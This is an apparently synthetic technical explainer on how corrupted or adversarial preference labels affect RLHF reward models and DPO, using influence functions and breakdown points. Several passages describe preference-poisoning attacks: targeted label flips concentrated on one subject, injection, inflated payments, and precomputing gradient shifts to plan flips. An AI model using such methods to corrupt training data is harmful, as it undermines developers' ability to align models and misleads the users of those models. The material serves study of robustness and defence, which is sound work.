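# How far corrupted or adversarial preference labels can move what a model learns

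## Preference training and the two measures of damage from bad data

Preference training is a stage in building language models. A judge, either a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. This mark is called a preference label, and the record of the prompt, the winner and the loser is called a comparison. Developers then adjust the model to favour responses like the marked ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

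Annotators get some labels wrong because they misread or tire, and someone who wants the model to misbehave may plant bad labels. How far these labels can move the model depends partly on how many there are and partly on the training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to maximize or minimize. Robust statistics, which studies estimation from partly bad data, has two standard measures of this effect. The influence function describes how a very small fraction of bad data changes an estimate, and the breakdown point is the fraction at which the estimate becomes useless.

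### From comparisons to behaviour

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. That model generates pairs of responses, and human labellers choose between them. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that assigns each response a number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model (the "policy") to produce responses with high reward.

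A choice between two responses is not a number, so the reward model needs an assumption that connects choices to rewards. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

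$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the labelled winner and $y_l$ the labelled loser. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and a corrupted comparison distorts those differences.

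*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for unreliable labellers. If two responses differ by 0.4 in reward, the model predicts that about 40% of labels will favour the worse one. Those labels are ordinary noise, and the size of the gap can't be recovered without them. Bad data, or corruption, means labels that arise in some other way.

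During reinforcement learning, a policy that chases reward without limit soon produces text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its numbers mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from the start of the pipeline:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

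Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Under the best policy for this objective, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the first has a reward higher by 1. The trained policy then favours the first by odds of 2.7 to 1 when $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta=0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ also makes errors in the reward affect behaviour more. A spurious 0.2 of reward multiplies the odds by 1.2 when $\beta=1$, and by 7.4 when $\beta=0.1$.

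Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, depends on the prompt alone. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses nothing except such differences. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons by minimising the DPO loss:

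$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The margin $m$ is the reward difference that the model implicitly assigns in favour of the labelled winner. It is negative when the model disagrees with the label. $\beta$ plays the same role as before, so to match a given reward gap, the log-odds between the two responses must shift by that gap divided by $\beta$.

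### Kinds of corruption

The simplest corruption is a label flip, which swaps the winner and loser of an existing comparison. Random flips, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button, don't depend on the content of the responses, and their effect is fairly mild. If careful annotators would prefer a response 90% of the time and each label is flipped with probability 10%, the response wins 82% of recorded comparisons, and the gap that the Bradley–Terry model infers between the two responses' scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. The model still ranks the two responses in the same order for any flip rate below one half.

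An adversary can do far more with the same number of flips. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) model an attacker who may flip up to $K$ of $N$ comparisons of their choice. The defender knows an upper bound on $K$ but not which labels changed, and has no clean data to check against. A targeted attacker selects flips that pull training toward a particular policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) formulates this as finding the smallest set of flips after which DPO produces a policy within a small distance of the attacker's target.

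Flipped labels can do more damage when they are concentrated on one subject. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern one subject and split 80 to 20, flipping 1% of all labels at random would change about one of those 100. An attacker who chooses which 1% to flip has 100 flips and needs only 31 of them to turn the split into 49 to 51.

Injection adds new comparisons to the dataset. The attacker writes the prompt and both responses as well as the label, so injection can cover subjects that have no honest comparisons. Against an existing majority, though, an injected comparison does less than a flip, because a flip removes a label from the majority as well as adding one to the minority. Reversing the 80 to 20 split by injection would take 61 new comparisons. Similarly, Yang and colleagues regard flipping as a practical attack because it does not require a large number of new pairs.

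Finally, some annotators are consistently wrong or hostile. One person may have misunderstood the guidelines, and another may have taken the job to sabotage the data. Their errors are systematic, so defences against them limit the weight of each annotator rather than each label.

The standard description of partly bad data is the ε-contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, presents it as a mixture:

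$$F_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon H$$

Each observation comes from $F$, the distribution of good data, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and from $H$, which can be any distribution, with probability $\varepsilon$, the contamination rate. Hampel judged that ordinary datasets usually contain 5–10% wrong values, and some published estimates for preference data exceed 20%.

For comparisons, *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) restricts $H$ to flipped labels and requires $\varepsilon$ to be below one half. The restriction to flipped labels matters because a single bad observation in Huber's model can be a number of any size, whereas a flipped label can only reverse the preference in a real comparison.

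In another respect, the mixture understates what an attacker can do, because its bad records arrive independently of the good ones. An attacker who has read the dataset can choose which good labels to destroy. A budget allows for this choice by letting the attacker flip any $K$ labels, or replace any $m$ of $n$ observations, and the contamination rate is then $K/N$ or $m/n$.

### Influence and breakdown

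Suppose five annotators rate a response 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5. The mean and the median are both 5. Now suppose the last rating becomes 1,000, through a typing error or malice. The mean rises to 204, but the median stays at 5 because 5 is still the middle value of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 1,000.

Milder cases are common in real data. Hampel reanalysed a set of ten measurements comparing two sleeping drugs, which textbooks had long used as an example of normally distributed data. One value, 4.6, lies far from the others. The mean of all ten is 1.58, while the robust estimates Hampel tried fall between 1.24 and 1.40, and the median is 1.30.

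The influence function makes this kind of sensitivity precise. Let $T(F)$ be the estimate that a method gives for data with distribution $F$. Replace a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with copies of one value $z$, and divide the change in the estimate by $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_z\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

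The symbol $\delta_z$ stands for a distribution with all its weight on $z$. For the mean $\mu$, the contaminated estimate is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon z$, so the influence of $z$ is $z-\mu$, which grows without bound as $z$ increases. In the example, the influence is 995, and one fifth of that is 199, the jump from 5 to 204. If a continuous distribution has density $f$ at its median, the influence on the median is $1/(2f)$ for every value above it and $-1/(2f)$ for every value below it, so a rating of 1,000 has no more influence than a rating of 7.

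An estimate has bounded influence if there is a limit to how much influence any single observation can have, however extreme. The median has bounded influence, unlike the mean. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains that this limit also bounds the estimate's approximate bias when the data deviate slightly from the distribution $F$. Roughly, a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of bad data can shift the estimate by at most $\varepsilon$ times the limit.

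An estimator has the stronger property of redescending if an observation's influence falls back to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. In one such estimator, proposed by Hampel, the influence grows in proportion to the observation's distance from the centre up to 2.5 median deviations, stays constant up to 4.5, and declines to zero at 9.5. A median deviation is the median distance of the data from their own median. The gradual decline gives doubtful values partial influence, whereas a rule that deletes everything beyond a fixed line could keep one value and delete another almost equal to it. The median does not redescend, because an observation's influence on it stays at the maximum however extreme the observation becomes.

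Fujisawa and colleagues extend the idea to comparisons. When a label is flipped, the better response is recorded as the loser. The higher that response's reward, the more clearly wrong the label is. A training objective redescends if the label's influence tends to zero as that reward grows without limit.

The breakdown point concerns large amounts of contamination. Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, describes it in the usual way, as the share of bad data that a statistic can tolerate before it becomes "arbitrary or meaningless". For a sample of $n$ observations, Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define it as the smallest fraction $k/n$ such that replacing $k$ observations can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one observation is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which goes to zero as the sample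 grows. The median's breakdown point is $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, where the brackets mean rounding down, so for five ratings it is 3/5. Replacing two of the five ratings with 1,000 can raise the median to 6 at most, but replacing three can raise it to 1,000.

In large samples, no reasonable estimate of a centre has a breakdown point above one half. Davies and Gather prove this for all estimates that shift along with the data when every observation shifts by the same amount. If half of a sample is replaced with a copy of the other half moved far away, no calculation on the resulting numbers can show which half is genuine.

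Their definition requires that results can lie infinitely far apart, and many results in preference learning cannot. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, and two rankings of the same responses can differ by no more than a complete reversal. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore work with the whole breakdown function. For each distance $\delta$, it gives the smallest contamination that can move the result by at least that distance:

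$$\varepsilon^{\star}(\delta)=\inf\Big\{\varepsilon>0:\ \sup_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\varepsilon} d\big(T(p),T(q)\big)\ge\delta\Big\}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the distribution of the clean data, $q$ is a corrupted version, and $d$ measures the distance between results. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same event. Letting $\delta$ go to infinity gives the ordinary breakdown point.

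Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, give a version of the breakdown point for finite samples, partly because they find the classical one too pessimistic. They count how many observations someone must change to move a statistic by a chosen amount. For the five ratings, moving the median by 1 takes two replacements, and moving it by more than 1 takes three. One replacement can move the mean by any amount. They also compute the largest shift that $m$ changed observations can cause. For the median of the five ratings, that shift is zero for one change, 1 for two changes, and unlimited for three.

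An estimate can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because the influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination, while the breakdown point is the amount needed to ruin the result. For example, a trimmed mean that deletes the highest 1% and lowest 1% of ratings before averaging has a bounded influence function. But with 1,000 ratings, it deletes only ten from the top. If an attacker supplies eleven of the 1,000 and sets each to one million, one survives and raises the average of the remaining 980 by about 1,000. Hampel gives the general rule that a trimmed mean's breakdown point equals the fraction trimmed from each end.

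The median can fail in the opposite way. If 51 annotators rate a response 2 and 50 rate it 9, the median is 2. If one annotator then changes a 2 to a 9, the median becomes 9. A single label has moved the result across most of a ten-point scale, even though the breakdown point is still 51/101, about as high as it can be. The formula for the median's influence shows the same sensitivity, since $1/(2f)$ becomes very large where few observations lie near the middle.

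Both measures are useful for preference data. A few hundred planted comparisons among hundreds of thousands are close to the situation that the influence function describes. The influence function is a slope at zero contamination, so extrapolating it to label noise of a fifth or more is risky.

### Ratings, inferred rewards and order

Training objectives fall into three families, which differ in whether they use the size of a preference or only its direction. Statisticians call information about size "cardinal" and information about direction alone "ordinal", and both words can describe either data or objectives. A rating of 8 out of 10 is cardinal data, and a comparison is ordinal data. An objective is cardinal if it depends on how much better one response is than another, and ordinal if it depends only on which response people prefer, or how often they prefer it.

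Objectives that fit direct ratings are cardinal in both senses, because annotators report numbers and the model learns from them. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and suffer less from bias and inconsistency, though each one carries little information. Some researchers have also asked annotators how strongly they prefer the winner, which makes the comparison data cardinal.

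Bradley–Terry reward models and DPO infer reward sizes from comparisons. Suppose response A beats response B in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 95%. From these rates alone, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's reward 0.4 above B's and B's 2.9 above C's. It also predicts that A would beat C about 97% of the time, even if no annotator ever compared the two.

The remaining family uses only order, so a rule that ranks A above B because a majority prefers A gives the same answer whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The Kemeny consensus, which Goibert and colleagues study, is the ranking that disagrees least, on average, with the pairwise orders in the data. Another ordinal goal is the von Neumann winner, a policy whose expected win rate against every other policy is at least one half. It depends on how often one response beats another but doesn't convert that frequency into a reward.

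DPO is easy to misplace in this scheme because it takes ordinal data but fits a reward difference, and the size of that difference affects the policy. Annotators only choose the better response and can't enter an extreme value such as 1,000, but the inferred gap has no upper limit. If A wins all of 100 comparisons with B, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Flipping one of those labels reduces it to 4.6.

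## Numerical ratings: influence grows with the number reported

Some developers ask annotators for a number, either a score for one response or the amount by which one response beats another. Developers usually fit a model to these numbers by minimising squared error, so each label pulls on the model in proportion to its distance from the model's prediction. This pull has no limit unless the scale has fixed ends, such as 1 and 10.

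### Squared error and its alternatives

Suppose a reward model describes each response by a list of features $\phi$, which are numbers computed by the network, and predicts the rating $w$ as $\phi^{\top}\theta$. The residual is the gap between the rating and the prediction. If developers choose $\theta$ to minimise the average squared residual, the influence of one rated response on $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(\phi,w)=H^{-1}\phi\,\big(w-\phi^{\top}\theta\big),\qquad H=\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]$$

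Doubling the residual doubles the influence. When all the ratings are for a single response, $\phi$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $w-\mu$, the influence on a mean.

On a scale from 1 to 10, one of 100 ratings can move a response's mean by at most 0.09, but several together can change which response ranks higher. If 90% of annotators rate a response 9 and a hostile 10% rate it 1, its mean falls from 9 to 8.2, below a rival with a mean of 8.5.

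Other losses weaken the link between a label's size and its pull. For a loss $\ell(u)$ of the residual $u$, the pull is the derivative $\ell'(u)$. Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, reviews several losses whose derivative is bounded. The best known is the Huber loss:

$$\ell(u)=\begin{cases}u^2/2 & |u|\le\xi\\ \xi|u|-\xi^2/2 & |u|>\xi\end{cases}$$

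Huber loss equals squared error for labels within a distance $\xi$ of the prediction, and the pull of labels farther away stays at $\xi$. With absolute error, every label pulls with the same strength, and the best fit to a set of ratings is their median. With Tukey's biweight, a label's pull rises and then falls as its residual grows, and it is zero for residuals larger than $\xi$.

The earlier ratings of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5 give an estimate of 5 under all of these losses. Changing the last rating separates them:

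| Method | Last rating is 7 | Last rating is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (mean) | 5.40 | 204 |
| Squared error, ratings capped at 10 | 5.40 | 6.00 |
| Huber loss, $\xi=1$ | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Absolute error (median) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Tukey's biweight, $\xi=4$ | 5.35 | 5.00 |

Tukey's biweight ignores the rating of 1,000, but an estimate of 1,000 is also a local minimum of its loss, because the four honest ratings are then too far away to have any influence. An optimiser that starts in the wrong place can stop there. To avoid this, Loh first fits a Huber loss, which has no false minima, and starts the redescending fit from that solution.

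The Huber loss limits the influence of a label but not that of the features. A label's contribution to the fit is at most $\xi$ times $\phi$, and $\phi$ can be large. *Adaptive Capped Least Squares* (2021) repeats a textbook proof that one observation can move a Huber regression fit without limit. In the proof, the observation's features grow without limit, and its label grows faster still. If the fit stayed bounded, this observation's contribution would become infinite while all the others stayed finite, so they could not balance it. Statisticians call this influence from extreme features leverage. An attacker who writes the responses can try to gain leverage by choosing the text, whereas one who only changes ratings has to use the features already in the data.

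### The case for asking how much

Open-ended numbers are easy to corrupt, so developers need a good reason to collect them. One reason, given in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), is that comparisons can't show which improvements matter most.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model A answers the first prompt better, and model B the second. A developer who cares more about the first prompt prefers A, and one who cares more about the second prefers B. Both developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they produce identical comparisons, however many they collect. An algorithm given only those comparisons must return the same model to both, so one developer gets the model they like less.

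The proof assumes that labels have no random variation. If they vary as the Bradley–Terry model supposes, how often people choose each response does indicate the size of the difference between them. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, yet the second improvement matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the frequency can't be observed.

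They therefore asked labelers for their willingness to pay, the largest sum they would give to receive the better response instead of the worse one. No money changed hands. For part of the data, labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Five labelers produced more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset published by Anthropic. The labelers reported that naming a sum took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. For a payment $w_i$ to move from response $y_i$ to response $y_i'$, the reward model minimises

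$$\sum_i\big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

A second version, cardinal DPO, replaces the reward difference with DPO's implicit one and fits the policy directly.

On held-out data, cardinal DPO predicted payments with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO, which shows that the payments are more than noise. This result is weaker evidence that the payments measure importance correctly, because only cardinal DPO trained on them, and the payments of a labeler who consistently overpaid for formal language would be predictable too.

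The most direct downstream test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which whole model they preferred. Cardinal DPO chose the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. In full training runs on the payment data, the two methods favoured the better response about equally often, 51.6% against 51.1%, but weighting each case by its payment gave cardinal DPO a lead of 56.7% to 52.8%. Cardinal DPO did worse on differences of style but had a higher win rate on the benchmark Arena-Hard, 5.9% against 3.8%. These gains fit the theory that payments direct training toward larger improvements.

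### One inflated payment

Whitfill and Slocum's experiments include honest disagreement but no deliberately false payments, though the effect of one can be calculated from their objective. As typical examples, they give a payment of 6.34 for a real answer over a meaningless error message and one of 0.13 for a slightly more formal definition. At the start of training, when the model scores the responses in each pair equally, the first payment pulls 49 times as hard as the second. This is intended, but a false payment of 1,000 would at that point pull 158 times as hard as the payment of 6.34.

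Suppose the responses in 1,000 comparisons differ only in formality. Labelers rate the more formal response 0.13 higher in 999 of them, and someone enters 1,000 in the last. A least-squares fit then gives formality a value of 1.13 instead of 0.13. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy is about 80,000 times as likely to produce the formal response as the other, compared with 3.7 times if the data were honest.

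Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, so that generous and frugal labelers count equally. As a side effect, this limits an inflated payment, because it raises the standard deviation it is divided by. However large it is, one of a labeler's $n$ payments can't exceed about $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. If the five labelers shared the work equally, each gave about 5,000 payments, and the limit is about 71 standard deviations.

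Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the labeler's other payments instead. If those have a standard deviation of 1, adding one false payment of 100 raises it to about 1.7 and shrinks every honest payment by about 42%. A false payment of one million would shrink them almost to zero, so a single entry could teach the model that the responses in a fifth of the dataset are equally good. Dividing by the median deviation would protect the honest payments but remove the limit on the false one, so developers would need a separate cap.

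A Huber loss would help less than the earlier table suggests. Each pair in the training data has one payment, from one labeler. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would still learn the reported number, because that number also minimizes the Huber loss. The loss protects only where other labels help determine the same quantity, as in the formality example. Several people judged a small set of pairs, with about 67% agreement, but the training data contain no second judgment that could reveal an inflated payment.

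Capping the payments themselves works even without a second opinion, but it discards some of the information the payments were meant to supply. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's examples, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and each of two improvements in style is worth 0.2. The correction outweighs up to 499 such improvements without a cap, but a cap of 1 lets six outweigh it. A serious improvement and a vital one also look the same if both are above the cap, which is the problem with comparisons that the payments were supposed to solve.

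Using the median has a similar drawback. If one factual correction in ten concerns medicine and receives a payment of 100, while the rest receive 1, the mean value of a correction is 10.9 and the median is 1. The large payments here are honest, but no one could tell them from planted ones by the numbers alone.

Developers can also keep the ratings and trust them less. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the rating gap between two responses to DPO. In their main method, RDPO, the loss for each comparison is

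$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(m-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\Big)$$

where $m$ is DPO's margin, $\Delta$ is the rating gap, and a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. They exchanged the ratings of the two responses in 10% and then 30% of the training data and left the preference labels alone. With $\beta_1=1/40$, performance fell quickly. With $\beta_1=1/10$, it hardly changed.

They also prove that, for a suitable $\beta_1$, RDPO's guaranteed error is no worse in order of magnitude than DPO's, however bad the ratings are. But that value depends on the ratings' average squared error, which a developer facing an attack doesn't know. Their other main method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared-error term to the DPO loss. At the setting they used, a rating gap that differs from the model's margin by 0.01 has as much influence as the preference label ever can, and that influence keeps growing with the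 difference.

### Do people compare more reliably than they score?

Even honest people may be worse at giving numbers than at comparing items. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups.

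| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
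| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task. If people compared two items by first scoring each one in their heads, the two groups should have made about the same number of errors. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, the error is the rate at which workers disagreed. The tagline task is probably the closest to judging a chatbot's prose, and comparing had an advantage of only two percentage points there.

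A comparison carries less information than a number, so comparisons may not be better overall even if they contain fewer errors per answer. Shah and colleagues derived the best achievable error for both kinds of data and found that it falls in proportion to the number of answers in each case, so comparisons are better only when their noise is low enough. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

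A common objection to scores is that people use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 4. John Langford, who was program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, reported that trying to correct for this by normalising reviewers' scores generally did harm. Many researchers concluded that only the order of each person's scores is usable.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores can identify the better item more often than rankings can, even when reviewers' scales are distorted. In the basic case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scale can be distorted in any way that still gives better items higher scores. Since nobody scores both items, a method that uses only each reviewer's ranking has to guess and is right half the time. Wang and Shah's method also chooses at random, but it picks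 the item with the higher score with probability $\tfrac12(1+w(d))$. Here $d$ is the gap between the scores, and $w$ can be any increasing function with values from 0 up to 1, such as $d/(1+d)$, so a larger gap makes the method more likely to pick that item.

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores higher by 0.8. Otherwise the worse item scores higher, but by only 0.5. The method is right 72% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second, or 52.8% on average. With any pair of distorted scales, if one assignment gives the worse item the higher score, the other assignment gives the better item the higher score by a larger gap. Always choosing the item with the higher score would be right only half the time in this example, and Wang and Shah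 show that no deterministic rule can beat guessing for every possible distortion.

The result shows that some information can be recovered from badly calibrated scores, but the gain can be tiny, and the method assumes that each reviewer's scores follow the true order. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd work for that reason. A saboteur violates this assumption, and one who gives the worse item a score of one million makes the method choose that item almost every time.

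### Graded preferences

Graded preferences fall between simple comparisons and open-ended numerical ratings. Annotators choose a response and mark how much better it is, for example slightly or significantly. Some developers weight the loss by grade. One published scheme multiplies it by 1, 2 or 3, so a false label at the top grade has three times the weight of one at the bottom.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* argues for finer grades on theoretical grounds, because they reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the grades as ordered categories, from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). The model learns thresholds that divide the range of possible reward differences into seven intervals, one for each label. The chance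 of a label depends on where the reward difference lies relative to that label's interval. Under this loss, a single label's pull on the reward difference stays between −1 and 1, so the model uses the strength of a preference without giving any annotator unlimited influence.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested two kinds of noise on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the milder test, they randomly moved labels one level up or down. The average score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, was 0.843 with clean labels and between 0.808 and 0.846 with noise, even when they moved every label. But a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The upward and downward errors also largely cancel, so the test provides little evidence about annotators who always exaggerate.

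The harsher test replaced labels with levels drawn at random. Replacing 25% of the labels, which reverses about 11% of the preferences, lowered the RewardBench average to 0.804. The paper describes this as matching the clean baseline, which is true on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654), but overstates the result on RewardBench. The RewardBench average fell to 0.757 with half the labels replaced and to 0.532, close to chance, with all of them replaced. An attacker able to change the same number of labels would do more damage by reversing the strongest preferences, from +3 to −3, which neither test included.

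## Bradley–Terry and DPO: what one wrong comparison does

Reward models and DPO both use the Bradley–Terry loss. Because annotators only choose between two responses, this loss limits how strongly a wrong label can push the model. The effect on the fitted rewards still varies widely, depending on how much the two responses differ and how tightly the other comparisons constrain the model.

### The influence of one comparison

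Suppose again that a reward model describes each response by a list of features $\phi$ and gives it the reward $\phi^{\top}\theta$. Let $v$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The margin is then $m=v^{\top}\theta$, and the loss $\ell=-\log\sigma(m)$ has the gradient

$$\nabla\ell=-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,v$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the prediction error, which is the probability the model gives to the opposite label.

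To find the influence of a comparison $z$, replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with copies of it. At the new fit $\theta_\varepsilon$, the average gradient must be zero:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ell(\theta_\varepsilon)\big]+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon=0$. The average gradient at the original fit is also zero, so that term drops out and leaves $H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_z(\theta)=0$. The solution is the influence function:

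$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=H^{-1}v\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big),\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))\,vv^{\top}\big]$$

The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the average loss. It measures how quickly the opposing gradient from the other comparisons grows as the parameters move.

A Bradley–Terry fit is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from features. Victoria-Feser (2000), in *Robust Logistic Regression for Binomial Responses*, derives the same formula for logistic regression and describes it as "unbounded in x and bounded in y", where x is the features and y is the label. The label enters the formula only through the prediction error, which lies between 0 and 1. Under squared error, the corresponding term is the residual, which has no limit.

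Suppose the model favours one response by a margin of 3. A label that agrees has a prediction error of 0.05, and a label that disagrees has one of 0.95, so the wrong label pulls about 20 times as hard. For a margin of $m$, the ratio is $e^m$. As the model becomes more certain, the wrong label's error rises from 0.95 towards 1. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that under DPO, the weight of a flipped label approaches a constant above zero as the label becomes more implausible to the model. DPO therefore limits the pull of a wrong label but is not redescending, meaning that the pull does not shrink back to zero for extreme errors. Some modified losses address this weakness.

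Low curvature magnifies these effects, because the formula divides by it. Curvature can be low because the model is confident. The factor $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.045 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. Curvature can also be low because few comparisons are relevant. If only 100 of 10,000 comparisons involve formality, and the responses in those 100 differ in nothing else, the other 9,900 don't constrain the value of formality. One bad label among the 100 then moves that value as far as it would in a dataset of 100.

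### A flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

Swapping the winner and loser reverses the sign of the margin. Since $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)=e^m$, the new loss is

$$-\log\sigma(-m)=-\log\sigma(m)+m$$

A flip therefore adds the margin itself to the loss. This has a useful consequence for DPO with a log-linear policy, in which $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\phi(x,y)^{\top}\theta}$. The normalising constants of the two responses cancel, and the margin becomes $m=\beta(v^{\top}\theta-b)$, where $b$ is the reference model's log-odds for the winner over the loser. This is a linear function of $\theta$, so its gradient is the same everywhere:

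$$\nabla\ell^{\text{flip}}-\nabla\ell=\nabla m=\beta v$$

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this identity by adding the pulls of the correct and flipped labels. The correct label pulls the model toward the better response with strength $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, and the flipped label pulls it away with strength $\beta\sigma(m)$. Both strengths depend on the current parameters, but their sum is always $\beta$. Anyone who knows the features can therefore calculate the gradient shift from every possible flip before training starts. Attackers can use these shifts to plan their flips, and Yang and colleagues use them to plan a defence.

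Flipping one of the $n$ comparisons used to train a reward model moves its parameters by roughly $-H^{-1}v/n$, where $v$ is the change in that comparison's gradient and $H$ is the curvature of the average loss. In DPO, the gradient change is proportional to $\beta$ and the curvature to $\beta^2$, so the parameters move in proportion to $1/\beta$. The change in the implied rewards does not depend on $\beta$.

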